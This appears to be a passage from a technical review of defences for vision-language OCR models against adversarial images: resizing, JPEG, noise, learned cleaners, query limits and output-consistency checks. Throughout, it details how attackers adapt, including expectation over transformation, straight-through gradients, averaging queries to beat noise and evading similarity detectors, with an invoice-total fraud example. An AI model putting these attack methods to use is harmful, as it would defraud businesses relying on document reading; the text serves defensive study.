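Adversarial training needs the model's weights and a great deal of computation. A service can instead change every submitted image before the model reads it. Some changes are fixed, such as JPEG compression, blurring or shrinking the page. Others are random, such as adding noise or resizing the page to a new random size for each upload. A service can also use a learned cleaner, a second neural network that redraws the page, ideally without the perturbation.

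All of these changes exploit the fact that an attacker fits a perturbation to one exact calculation, from the pixels of the uploaded file to the returned text. Adding a step to that calculation can make the perturbation less effective. How much accuracy this restores depends mainly on whether the attacker expected the step.

### What shrinking, blurring and JPEG remove

A service can halve a page's width and height by averaging each block of 2×2 pixels. If an attack at 8/255 has changed the four pixels in a block by +8, −8, −8 and +8 grey levels, the changes average to zero and disappear. If the signs are random, the average change in a block is typically about 4 levels, half the change made to each pixel. Shrinking the page to a quarter of its width and height leaves about 2 levels. A printed stroke several pixels wide survives because all its pixels are dark. Blurring also averages neighbouring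 pixels but keeps the page at its original size.

JPEG compression represents each 8×8 block of pixels with 64 numbers, from the block's overall brightness to its finest detail, and rounds each one. At quality 75, the usual tables round the average brightness to about the nearest grey level but round the number for the finest detail to a multiple of about 50, so anything between −25 and 25 becomes zero. A random pattern of ±8 grey levels typically changes each number by about 8, so on a plain background the pattern's finest detail vanishes while its coarser parts mostly survive. Much more of the pattern survives at quality 95, where the rounding is about five times finer.

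An attacker who expects these steps can plan for them. If the attacker raises all four pixels in a 2×2 block by 8, their average also rises by 8, so shrinking the image doesn't remove the change. Against JPEG, the attacker can concentrate all the change allowed in a block on a few of its 64 frequency coefficients. Even the highest-frequency coefficient can then change by about 50, which is enough to survive rounding at quality 75.

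A white-box attacker can treat a fixed change to the image as one more step in the pipeline. If that step breaks the gradient, the attacker can use a differentiable copy or a straight-through gradient. Keeping the setting secret offers some protection, but there are only a few sensible page sizes and JPEG qualities to guess. An attacker who searches by queries doesn't have to guess, because every transcript already includes the effect of the fixed change.

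### The cost on small print

Small print and adversarial patterns both consist of fine detail, so a change that removes one tends to damage the other. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 3,500 pixels high. At that size, a decimal point in a 6-point footnote is two or three pixels wide. If the service shrinks the page to 1,280 pixels high, the decimal point is about one pixel wide. The footnote's capital letters are then about six pixels tall, while capitals in 10-point type are still ten or eleven.

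Black ink differs from white paper by around 200 grey levels, whereas an attack at 8/255 changes a pixel by at most 8. A black decimal point therefore usually survives shrinking as a grey smudge, but a pale one may not.

Shrinking dense pages could severely reduce DeepSeek-OCR's precision. If a page yields half as many vision tokens, each token has to represent twice as much text, which sharply reduced precision in Wei and colleagues' tests. The loss could easily exceed the damage from a weak attack.

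Shrinking the image lowers scores much less on ordinary document questions. Han and colleagues asked 403 questions about 96 pages with plain, unoptimised watermarks. When they limited the longer side to 1,280 pixels, the average answer similarity (ANLS) fell from 0.858 to 0.840 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.815 to 0.810 for InternVL2.5. Qwen2.5-VL scored slightly higher at 1,600 pixels than at the original size, so differences this small may be noise. A single wrong digit also barely lowers ANLS.

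Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA on distorted photographs that contained no attack. They applied each kind of distortion at five strengths and measured how much of its score the model lost between the mildest and the strongest. The table gives this loss on general questions for ordinary CLIP and two of the robust encoders, FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L.

| Distortion | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
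| Gaussian noise | 19.2% | 23.8% | 14.8% |
| Defocus blur | 15.0% | 19.6% | 19.0% |
| JPEG compression | 10.4% | 1.9% | −0.7% |
| Pixelation | 5.4% | 6.0% | 1.4% |

Each distortion has its own scale of strengths, so the table can't show that noise is inherently more harmful than JPEG, but it is useful for comparing encoders. Both robust encoders tolerate heavy JPEG compression much better than CLIP does, so adding JPEG preprocessing would probably reduce accuracy less in a service that uses an adversarially trained encoder than in one that uses CLIP. Blur is a worse choice for such a service, because both robust encoders lose more accuracy from it than CLIP does. The gap is even wider on captions, where blur lowers CLIP's score by 27% and FARE's by 61%.

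Few questions about photographs depend on a stroke one pixel wide, so the same distortions could cost more on invoices.

### Resizing pages with adversarial watermarks

The best evidence on resizing as a defence for documents comes from Han and colleagues, who tested it against their adversarial watermarks. They shrank the attacked versions of the same 96 pages so that the longer side was at most 1,920, 1,600 or 1,280 pixels. They also made a second set of attacked pages, optimising each watermark for several page sizes at once.

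The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), measured only on questions the model answered correctly on the clean page at the same size.

| Model | Longer side, at most | Plain watermark | Attack for the original size | Attack for several sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | No limit | 4.23% | 97.62% | 85.98% |
| | 1,920 pixels | 7.65% | 25.33% | 40.90% |
| | 1,600 pixels | 6.10% | 19.63% | 22.81% |
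| | 1,280 pixels | 9.09% | 16.58% | 32.89% |
| InternVL2.5 | No limit | 9.42% | 72.02% | 69.25% |
| | 1,920 pixels | 10.50% | 67.40% | 67.68% |
| | 1,600 pixels | 10.44% | 62.91% | 66.48% |
| | 1,280 pixels | 10.83% | 48.89% | 63.89% |

Limiting images to 1,280 pixels protected Qwen2.5-VL well against an attacker who didn't expect the limit. The attack's success rate fell from 97.62% to 16.58%, compared with 9.09% for a plain watermark. When the attacker had planned for several image sizes, the rate was about twice as high, at 32.89%. On InternVL2.5, the same limit reduced the success rate from 72.02% to 48.89%, but only to 63.89% when the attacker had planned for several sizes.

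At 1,280 pixels, the restored share of ANLS for Qwen2.5-VL is 0.92 against the unprepared attacker and 0.77 against the prepared one, taking the plain watermark at the original size as the starting point. For InternVL2.5, the corresponding shares are 0.45 and 0.14.

The two models probably differ because they process large pages differently. Qwen2.5-VL accepts images of up to nearly 13 million pixels, so it reads most scans at close to full size, and a limit of 1,280 pixels changes the image it receives. InternVL2.5 fits each page into at most twelve tiles of 448×448 pixels, or about 2.4 million pixels, plus a small overview. It therefore shrinks large scans even without the added resizing, and the attacker has already optimised the watermark with that step included. DeepSeek-OCR also fits pages into a limited number of tiles, so extra resizing may protect it about as little as it protects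 InternVL2.5.

Even the figure of 32.89% for Qwen2.5-VL probably understates what an informed attacker could do. The attack optimised for several sizes did worse at 1,600 pixels than at 1,280 or 1,920, which suggests that it covered some sizes better than others. Han and colleagues don't report an attack on a single known size limit, but if a service always shrinks pages to 1,280 pixels, an attacker could optimise for that size alone, just as the original attack did for full-size pages. The results also come from strong changes inside visible strokes, so they may not hold for a faint perturbation of 8/255 over the whole page.

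### Expectation over transformation

In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several random defences for image classifiers, including random resizing and padding, random cropping, and randomly switching off parts of the network. These seemed to solve this problem because an attacker can't know in advance which random choices the service will make. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked such defences with expectation over transformation (EOT), a method first developed to make adversarial objects that fool a classifier from many angles. According to *TopoReformer*, the attack reduced the accuracy of three prominent random defences to nearly zero.

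The attacker doesn't need to know which random change the service will make, only the range it chooses from. EOT looks for a perturbation that works well on average over that range:

minimise over δ the average of L(t(x + δ), y) over random changes t, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here t is one random change, such as adding a particular pattern of noise, y is the text the attacker wants, and L is the token-level loss. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD) with an average in each step:

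1. Draw K random changes, t₁ to t_K, from the range that the service uses.
2. Apply each one to the current image, run the model, and compute the gradient of the loss back to the pixels of the unaltered file.
3. Average the K gradients:

   ĝ = (1/K) Σₖ ∇L(tₖ(x + δ), y)

4. Move the pixels against ĝ, clip them to the budget, and repeat with fresh random changes.

Each gradient has a part that depends on the particular random change and a part that all the changes share. The first part points in a different direction each time, so averaging the gradients shrinks it, to about a quarter of its size with 16 draws, and leaves the shared part unchanged. The averaged gradient therefore leads towards perturbations that work under most of the changes.

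A low average loss also guarantees that the attack will work on most draws the attacker has never seen. Suppose the attacker wants a "1" at the start of the invoice total and reduces the average loss on that token to 0.069. The loss is never negative, so it can reach 0.69 on at most one draw in ten. Below 0.69, the model gives "1" a probability above one half, so it is the most probable token. If the model reads the preceding text normally, it will therefore write "1" for at least nine out of ten random changes. Drawing again doesn't help the service, because the new change comes from the same range.

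EOT multiplies the attacker's computation per step by K, and a perturbation that works for every change is harder to find than one that works for a single change. If the range of changes is wide enough, no such perturbation may exist within the budget. Random defences are strongest in this case, but the changes must also leave the print readable, which limits their range.

In the watermark results, optimising for several sizes is a simple form of EOT in which the random change is the page size. On Qwen2.5-VL, it lowered the attack's success rate at the original size by about 12 percentage points. If a service picked one of the three limits at random for each page, the ordinary attack on Qwen2.5-VL would succeed about 21% of the time and the attack optimised for several sizes about 32%. On InternVL2.5, the rates would be about 60% and 66%. Random resizing would therefore be somewhat useful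 for Qwen2.5-VL and of little use for InternVL2.5.

An attacker without the service's weights can also use EOT by averaging over random changes to the image on an open model, then sending the resulting image to the service, as in *Omni-Attack*.

Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested a related attack on captions for 1,000 photographs. At a budget of 16/255, it made five commercial models describe a scene of the attacker's choice 35% to 68% of the time. They also tested common input transformations as a defence, and a simple EOT version of the attack withstood them better. Captioning the study's 224×224-pixel photographs is very different from transcribing pages, but the finding suggests that attackers can prepare for random changes even when the model's weights are hidden.

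### Random noise on LLaVA

Random noise largely averages out over the pixels that a model combines into one token, so it cannot work by drowning out the perturbation. Suppose a service adds noise with a standard deviation of 16 grey levels, twice the largest change that an attack at 8/255 can make. The noise hides the attack on any single pixel. But a vision token in DeepSeek-OCR covers about 64×64 pixels, and the average of the noise over those 4,096 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.25 levels. An attacker who darkens the whole patch by 8 levels shifts its average by 32 times that amount. The same applies to any pattern of +8 and −8 whose effects the model adds up across the patch.

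Noise must work differently. Malik and colleagues suggest that clean images lie in a broad region where the vision encoder behaves steadily, so a little noise hardly changes how the model interprets them, and that an attack pushes the image's features into an unusual, unstable region, where noise can easily shift them.

Their measurements on LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder support this account. As they increased the noise, the features of attacked images moved much further than those of clean images. Stronger noise also brought the features of attacked images closer to those of their clean versions, raising the cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. With an adversarially trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95, which left little room for improvement, and noise hardly changed it.

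Malik and colleagues added uniform or Gaussian noise to images before LLaVA captioned them or answered questions about them. When LLaVA used ordinary CLIP, the noise raised its scores under the APGD-Ensemble attack from near zero to about the level of the adversarially trained models, and it kept most of its accuracy on clean images. That level is still low, since the adversarially trained models averaged only about 14% to 30% on question answering at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

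The attacker's knowledge is crucial to this result. Malik and colleagues call the setting "black-box", but their attacker has LLaVA's weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of the noise. In one set of tests, the attacker doesn't expect any noise. The gains also hold in a harder test, where the attacker uses EOT, averaging the loss over several noisy copies whose noise covers the defence's range. No test limits the attacker to reading the returned text.

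The EOT result seems to conflict with the failure of random defences in 2018. Strong noise may leave fewer perturbations that work, but a weak attack is at least as likely an explanation. Averaging over a few noisy copies leaves some randomness in the gradient, and APGD adjusts its steps according to measured progress, so a loss that varies between draws may mislead it. Malik and colleagues state that the gains don't extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers and describe noise as a practical defence against less informed attackers.

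Changing the prompt takes even less computation. Malik and colleagues added a warning to LLaVA's prompt that the image might be, or was, adversarial, and also tried putting random characters or an unrelated sentence before the instruction. Under the APGD-Ensemble attack, these changes helped only marginally with ordinary CLIP and somewhat more with robust encoders.

Adding noise reduces accuracy only slightly on clean photographs, but it may reduce it more on small print. A pale decimal point might cover 2×2 pixels and be 15 levels darker than the paper. If the noise has a standard deviation of 16 levels, the average of four pixels still varies by about 8 levels, so the decimal point is less than two standard deviations from blank paper. Noise alone will produce equally dark specks in many places on the page. A black decimal point stands out by about 25 standard deviations, so the noise won't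 hide it. A service could measure this loss on its own invoices, without running any attack, by comparing how totals and decimal points are read before and after adding noise. Some loss of accuracy may be justified because noise also interferes with attacks that search by queries.

### Learned cleaning for OCR

A learned cleaner is a model trained to remove the attack from an image while preserving the text. The usual design is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. One trained only on clean text should rebuild strokes well and adversarial patterns badly. *TopoReformer*, which describes a new cleaner for OCR, reports that earlier cleaners of this kind often reduced accuracy on clean images.

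Its autoencoder trains on clean images with an extra term in the loss:

loss = reconstruction error + λ · (L₁ + L₂)

The terms L₁ and L₂ compare distances between the images in a training batch with distances between their compressed versions. Persistent homology, a method from topology, selects the pairs of images whose distances matter most. If two images are far apart before compression, the loss pushes their compressed versions to be equally far apart. A second network, the reformer, then adjusts the rebuilt image to suit the text recogniser, which stays unchanged.

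*TopoReformer* argues that adversarial changes disturb local pixels but leave the overall structure intact, including the loops and continuity of strokes. However, its extra loss compares whole images with one another, so it doesn't directly protect the loop of an "e" or the gap that separates a "c" from an "o".

Most of the tests use single handwritten characters, either digits from MNIST or letters from EMNIST. The table gives EMNIST results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The recogniser is about 94% accurate on clean letters, and this is the baseline for the restored share. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is an attack that works much like a straight-through gradient.

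| Attack on EMNIST | Undefended | With the cleaner | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, strong setting | 33.9% | 68.8% | 0.58 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.52 |
| EOT | 1.4% | 73.3% | 0.78 |
| EOT with BPDA | 1.4% | 58.9% | 0.62 |
| BPDA | 2.0% | 12.8% | 0.12 |

The Carlini-Wagner result is weaker evidence than it looks because the attack was not adapted to the cleaner. The PGD budgets of 0.005 and 0.01, about 1.3/255 and 2.6/255, are well below the 8/255 that Sun and colleagues use. On MNIST digits, attacks at these budgets barely affected the undefended recogniser, which still scored nearly 97%. On EMNIST at the smaller budget, the recogniser scored slightly lower with the full cleaner (84.5%) than with no defence (84.9%).

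BPDA alone had an attack success rate of 84% on letters and 81% on digits, with a restored share of only about 0.12 on both. Adding EOT to BPDA reduced the success rate on letters to 44%. *TopoReformer* takes this as evidence that the cleaner reshapes the gradients in a useful way. A simpler reading is that the combined attack was badly tuned, since an attacker can always leave out the averaging and use BPDA alone, which is stronger. EOT is also meant for random defences, and the only likely source of randomness in this one is a sampling step inside the reformer. The BPDA-only results are therefore the relevant ones for an attacker who knows about the cleaner.

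The tests on OCR used images of single words and five older recognisers. The attack, FAWA, hides its changes in a watermark and is designed to make the recogniser output a chosen word. Cleaning the whole word didn't work, so the researchers cut each word into characters, cleaned them one at a time and rejoined them. They left out the reformer to keep the system simple.

Cleaning the images reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% on all five recognisers to 44–88%, and raised accuracy on individual characters from 47–75% to 65–86%. Transcripts could still contain errors even when the attack failed. With the recogniser CRNN, for example, the success rate fell from 100% to 79%, but 29% of the characters were still wrong.

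These figures come from tests on words containing only upper-case and lower-case letters, with no digits, and the adaptive attacks were limited to single characters. Cleaning a page would also require a separate stage to find every character, and an attacker could target that stage too. There appears to be no published test of this kind of cleaner in front of a generative OCR model.

Cleaning can also change how a character looks in an image that has not been attacked. In one example from *TopoReformer*, the recogniser misread an unattacked letter "i" but read it correctly after cleaning. The same process could redraw an unclear "7" as a sharp "1", and the OCR model would then read the wrong digit with no sign that the original scan was unclear.

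## How randomness slows an attacker who searches by queries

Random changes to the image can hinder an attacker who sees only transcripts much more than one who has the model's weights. An attacker with the weights can average out the changes on their own computer, while one who sees only transcripts must query the service for every repeat and learns just one number from each pair of queries, the difference between two similarity scores. The randomness may slow this second attacker even if it wouldn't stop a finished adversarial image from working. It only has to change the transcripts more than the attacker's small probes do, because the attacker then can't tell which probe did more damage.

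### The cost of averaging out the noise

In the search that Sun and colleagues ran on DeepSeek-OCR, the attacker adds a random pattern to the page, then subtracts it, and compares the losses of the two transcripts. Let Δ be the difference between the losses when the service adds no randomness. Now suppose that the service adds fresh noise to every upload, so that the loss from a single reading varies around its average with standard deviation s. The variances of two independent readings add up, so the noise in the measured difference has standard deviation

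√(s² + s²) = s√2

If the attacker repeats the pair n times and averages the differences, this falls to s√(2/n). It equals Δ when

n = 2s²/Δ²

For example, if Δ = 0.004 and s = 0.02, or about 16 and 80 characters on a page of 4,000, then n = 2 × 0.0004 / 0.000016 = 50. The search makes up to 160 probe calls per page, so making each one 50 times takes up to 8,000 calls. With the initial call and the 20 checks, the maximum total rises from 181 to 8,021.

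Even after 50 repeats, the remaining noise is as large as the difference the attacker wants to measure. If the noise follows a normal distribution, an attacker using a single pair identifies the more damaging probe 56% of the time. This rises to 84% with 50 repeats and to 98% with 200 repeats, or 32,000 probe calls.

Noise also affects the checks after each update, because the attacker keeps the image with the lowest measured loss so far. Among 20 loss readings of equally harmless images, the lowest would typically be about 0.037 below the average, nine times the assumed Δ. The attacker could therefore keep a useless image unless they repeat the checks too, which would add about 1,000 calls.

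The attacker can use the 8,000 probe calls slightly better by drawing a new pattern for every pair instead of repeating the old ones. For a smooth loss, the estimated gradient is then about as accurate as without the defence, while repeating patterns gives only about 70% of that accuracy. The attack still needs roughly 50 times as many calls as it would without the defence.

The inputs are illustrative because no value of s seems to have been published for a generative OCR service. Sun and colleagues planned to measure how much the text varies by itself by reading clean pages ten times each, but had not done so in their pilot. Doubling s or halving Δ quadruples the number of repeats.

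### Random noise on image classifiers

The published tests of this defence use image classifiers, which return a score for each category or a single label, not a string. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, added Gaussian noise of size ν to every image before classifying it. They found that the protection depends on the ratio of ν to μ, the size of the attacker's probes. This also follows from the derivation above. For a smooth loss and small changes, s is proportional to ν and Δ to μ, so the number of repeats grows with (ν/μ)².

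Qin and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs. The bound grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object that a defender needs a lower bound, because an upper bound gives only the most queries the search could take and can't rule out a much faster attack.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested noise as a defence against five score-based attacks. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 12.75/255 and up to 10,000 queries per image. Noise of 0.01 and 0.02 of the full pixel range, about 2.6 and 5.1 grey levels, reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.9% and 2.1%. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

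| Attack | No defence | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 97.0% | 83.8% |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 77.0% | 67.6% |
| Bandit | 99.6% | 53.2% | 53.3% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 64.5% | 52.2% |
| Square | 100% | 85.9% | 75.5% |

NES is the attack most relevant to OCR because it estimates a gradient from random patterns, much like Sun and colleagues' search. The defence mainly slowed NES rather than stopping it. The weaker noise hardly reduced its success rate but raised the average number of queries in successful attacks from about 1,400 to 2,100. The stronger noise raised it to about 3,000.

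Limiting the number of queries doesn't reliably make noise more effective. Fu and colleagues gave Square, which randomly changes square blocks of the image, up to 2,500 queries against three ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy under attack was 2% to 15% without a defence and 46% to 73% with noise, which lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.4 to 4.3 points. The restored share was about 0.46 to 0.68. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) allowed only 1,000 queries, yet Square still succeeded on 83.5% of images against ResNet-50 with noise of 0.01.

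The studies used different classifiers and may also have counted successes differently. A classifier with random noise can label the same image correctly on one reading and wrongly on the next. A study that counts one wrong label as a success will report a higher success rate than one that requires the image to fool the classifier on most readings. An invoice fraudster may need only one success, because the service might read a submitted invoice just once.

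In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) added random noise to a classifier's internal features instead of its pixels. They adjusted feature noise and pixel noise so that each lowered clean accuracy by about two points, then ran the Square attack on ImageNet for up to 10,000 queries. Without a defence, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

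| Classifier | Clean accuracy, undefended | Under attack, pixel noise | Under attack, feature noise | Restored share, pixel / feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.2% | 17.8% | 22.2% | 0.24 / 0.30 |
| ResNet50 | 80.4% | 39.8% | 41.5% | 0.49 / 0.52 |
| ViT | 79.2% | 60.9% | 62.9% | 0.77 / 0.79 |

The choice of classifier matters much more here than where the noise is added. ViT is a transformer, as are parts of many modern vision encoders, but this alone doesn't show that OCR models would benefit as much.

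Much of the newest work alters the returned scores rather than the image. The methods in *Random Logit Scaling*, *Dashed Line Defense* and Javeri and colleagues' study mislead the attacker about how close the classifier is to changing its answer, without changing the label. A service that returns only text gains nothing from these methods because it already withholds its scores. Altering the text in a similar way would give customers wrong transcripts.

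### Attacks that use only a label

Tests in which the attacker sees only the label are closer to the string-only case. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues ran the label-only attack SignFlip on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Pixel noise raised ResNet50's accuracy under attack from 20.5% to 85.5%, restoring 84% of the accuracy lost to the attack, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 97.7% to 93.5%. They did not test a version of SignFlip that averages several readings.

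Label-only attacks usually look for the point where the answer changes, often by repeatedly halving an interval. If noise causes a single wrong answer, the attacker can discard the half that contains this point. But noise doesn't defeat every such attack. RayS, which Salaun and colleagues also used against OCR software, remained more effective than the score-based attacks even against classifiers with defences.

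Noise could disrupt RayS more when the service returns a transcript, because the attack stops at any change in the text, even if the noise caused it on a harmless image. The attacker could avoid this by ignoring small differences or checking only the line with the invoice total.

### How the attacker can adapt

An attacker who averages repeated readings from the service is applying expectation over transformation (EOT) through queries, which works well against noise on classifiers. Dashtbani and colleagues varied how many readings the Square attack averaged for each image it tried on CIFAR-10, with noise of 0.01. The success rate rose from 57% with one reading to 83% with ten and 97% with 25. It then fell to 84% with 100 readings, probably because so many repeats left too few queries for the search itself. Averaging also raised the mean number of queries in successful attacks, from 48 with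 one reading to about 1,800 with ten.

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues found that averaging repeated readings of each image weakens both pixel noise and feature noise. They tested the Square attack against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. With one reading per image and 1,000 queries, accuracy was 52.9% under pixel noise and 54.5% under feature noise. With ten readings and 10,000 queries, it fell to 13.3% and 21.1%, and the restored share for pixel noise dropped from 0.54 to 0.14. Even when the total stayed at 1,000 queries, averaging ten readings reduced accuracy to 35.0% with pixel noise and 37.3% with feature noise.

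Larger probes can help an attacker more than averaging does. Qin and colleagues tested NES on ImageNet with noise 20 times the size of the probes, and it failed on 76.2% of images. Averaging ten readings, with ten times as many queries, reduced the failure rate only to 69.1%. The formula suggests that ten repeats are probably far too few at that ratio. In a separate comparison on ResNet-50, they tuned both the probe size and the number of readings in the attacker's favour, and NES failed on only 24.5% of images with the same noise.

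This also explains why small noise looked so effective in early results. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that it could neutralise most of the eight attacks they tested while almost preserving clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues argue that this work overestimated the defence because it didn't consider attackers who use larger probes. But probes can also be too large. On ImageNet, increasing the probe size μ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

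The search on DeepSeek-OCR could use somewhat larger probes. Sun and colleagues planned settings up to 4/255, slightly below noise of 0.02 (5.1/255). Increasing the probe size from 1/255 to 4/255 would cut the number of repeats by a factor of 16 if the loss were smooth. Rounding and JPEG compression make the loss far from smooth, so the actual saving could be very different.

Random noise could give a string-only attacker information that a fixed reading hides. Suppose the service always reads the first digit of the total as "7", whichever of two probes the attacker submits. The loss is flat, and repeating the calls reveals nothing. With added noise, the service might write "1" in 6% of readings of one probe and 4% of readings of the other. By the same calculation as before, about 240 repeats of the pair would reduce the noise to the size of this difference. The attacker could then see which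 probe was closer to changing the digit. Qin and colleagues describe how noise replaces the loss that the attacker optimises with a smoothed version of it. Nobody appears to have tested how much this helps an attacker against OCR, but it could matter most in targeted attacks.

A transfer attack does not search by repeated queries, although noise may still make the finished image less effective. Qin and colleagues did not test transfer attacks, and Nguyen, Lao and colleagues left them for future work.

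### The cost in clean transcripts

Noise can change a classifier's scores without changing its label, so it can hide the attacker's signal without affecting ordinary users. When an OCR system returns only text, noise affects the attacker's measurements only if it changes that text. If a page has one correct transcript and two readings of it differ, at least one must contain an error.

At the illustrative value of s = 0.02, noise would make the number of wrong characters on a clean 4,000-character page vary by about 80, and customers would probably notice. Ordinary errors already affect 3 to 4% of characters, or 120 to 160 on such a page. The service can't confine the noise to unimportant words, so some of the extra errors may fall on totals and account numbers.

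The trade-off may be better than this if noise disturbs attacked pages more than clean ones, as it did with photographs in Malik and colleagues' tests. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues found a related effect in classifiers, where the added noise had more influence relative to the attacker's probes as an image moved towards an adversarial one. A generative OCR service might therefore return stable text to honest users but become unstable once an attack is under way. However, the search starts from a clean page, so the noise would disturb the first probes least.

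Training can make a model more tolerant of noise. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on noisy images, which let them increase the noise from 0.02 to 0.05. The Square attack's failure rate rose from 11.6% to 37.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 92.4%. An OCR developer could fine-tune on noisy scans in the same way, although training can't recover a pale decimal point that the noise has covered.

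Adversarially trained classifiers also tolerate more noise, and the two defences work well together. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues attacked a small CIFAR-10 classifier using Square with 1,000 queries and measured accuracy of 32.5% with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with feature noise alone and 77.8% with both. They did not report how the combination performed against an attacker who averages several readings.

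### Query limits and near-duplicate detection

A limit on submissions makes the extra queries take longer. Suppose a service allows 500 pages per account per day. A search of 181 calls fits into one day, while one of 8,021 calls takes more than two weeks. An attacker could shorten this by spreading the calls over several accounts. A business that processes thousands of invoices a day would also need a higher limit. Sun and colleagues did not test the submission limits of any commercial service.

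Services can also try to detect the search. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes detectors that keep a buffer of recent queries and flag any new one that is too similar to them. Queries that differ from one page by only a few grey levels are likely to be flagged. An attacker who averages over the randomness has to submit more of these queries, which makes them easier to detect.

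A stricter similarity threshold catches more attacks but flags more honest users, and Hooda and colleagues derive limits on how good this trade-off can be. The trade-off may be especially poor for documents, because two invoices from the same supplier can share a logo, a layout and most of their text, and employees may scan the same page twice. A detector that compares small regions might distinguish these cases from attacks better, but it would have to tolerate ordinary differences between scans.

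Attackers can also adapt to these detectors. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) introduced an early detector and "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to evade this kind of detection. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can also leave long intervals between queries, which forces the service to store and search a long history.

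## Comparing and combining several readings of the same page

An output-consistency check compares several readings of a page before the service returns any text. Without this check, a service that adds random noise and reads the page once returns whatever text comes out.

The check needs no training, and most versions work with any model, including one the service rents from another company. It adds to the cost of reading, and it can't detect an error that every reading shares.

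### From several transcripts to a decision

For a scanned invoice, a check could run as follows:

1. Make several readings. The service might read the original scan, a slightly smaller copy and a compressed copy, or give the scan to three different models.
2. Align the transcripts. If one reading skips a line, all its later characters shift, and a comparison position by position would find errors down the rest of the page. Alignment uses the same shortest list of edits as the character error rate (CER).
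3. Measure the disagreement, for example as the average edit distance between pairs of transcripts, divided by their length.
4. Compare the result with a threshold, which the service sets beforehand on clean pages. If it can afford to flag 2% of clean pages, it picks the value that 98% of them stay below. This takes no attacked pages, so the threshold doesn't depend on a particular attack.
5. Accept the page, read it again with a stronger model, or send it to a person.

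Suppose two readings of the example invoice give the total as 71,522.50 and a third gives 11,522.50. If the page has 500 characters and the readings are otherwise identical, the average disagreement over the three pairs is (0 + 1/500 + 1/500) / 3, or about 0.0013. With ordinary errors in 3 to 4% of characters, two readings of a clean page can easily differ by more than that, so no practical threshold for the whole page would catch the false total. The service also has to compare totals, account numbers and other critical fields exactly, which means finding the same field in every transcript.

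### Which errors each check catches

Reading the same file twice with the same settings is nearly useless. A model that always picks the most probable token will normally produce the same transcript again. Sampling tokens at random gives different transcripts, but they all depend on the same distorted vision tokens. Something else has to change between readings, such as the image, the model or the instruction.

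| Check | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of altered copies | A perturbation that fits one exact version of the image | A perturbation optimised for many versions |
| Readings by different models | A perturbation that works on one vision encoder, or a mistake peculiar to one model | A mistake that all the models make |
| Length and repetition | Runaway loops, empty output, a transcript that stops early | A wrong digit |
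| Sums and check digits | An amount that no longer matches the others | A false name, or several amounts changed consistently |

Checks on length, repetition and sums need almost no extra computation because they use a transcript that the service already has. Either the length check or the repetition check could have caught the runaway transcript from DeepSeek-OCR. The length check can compare the transcript's length with the amount of ink on the page, since the service doesn't know in advance how long the transcript of a clean image would be. Tables with many identical entries may set off the repetition check by mistake.

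On the example invoice, the subtotal of 60,750.00 and the tax of 10,772.50 add up to 71,522.50, so a total of 11,522.50 fails the test. To pass it, the attacker would have to change another amount, which Pintore and colleagues' results suggest is much harder. Checking the sum does not protect the supplier's bank account number, but some account numbers contain check digits that allow a similar test.

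### Altered copies and VALD

Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, compared readings of altered copies to protect models that caption photographs. Their method avoids captioning most images more than once:

1. Make ten altered copies by cropping, masking random pixels, blurring and compressing the image.
2. Run only the vision encoder on the original and the copies, and average the similarity between the original's features and each copy's. Accept the image if the average is above a threshold that 95% of clean images pass.
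3. Otherwise, caption all eleven images. A small language model turns each caption into a vector, and a formula measures how far the captions diverge. Accept the original caption if no two diverge too much.
4. If they do, give the eleven captions to a larger language model, without the image. It writes a new caption from the details that most of them share.

The tests used 1,000 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Two of the attacks, MF-ii and MixAttack, use the vision encoder's weights, while M-Attack transfers from other models. The table shows how closely LLaVA's captions matched captions written by people, on a scale where 1 is best.

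| Attack | Undefended | With VALD | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.722 | 0.723 | n/a |
| MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.716 | 0.99 |
| MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.701 | 0.93 |
| M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.673 | 0.86 |

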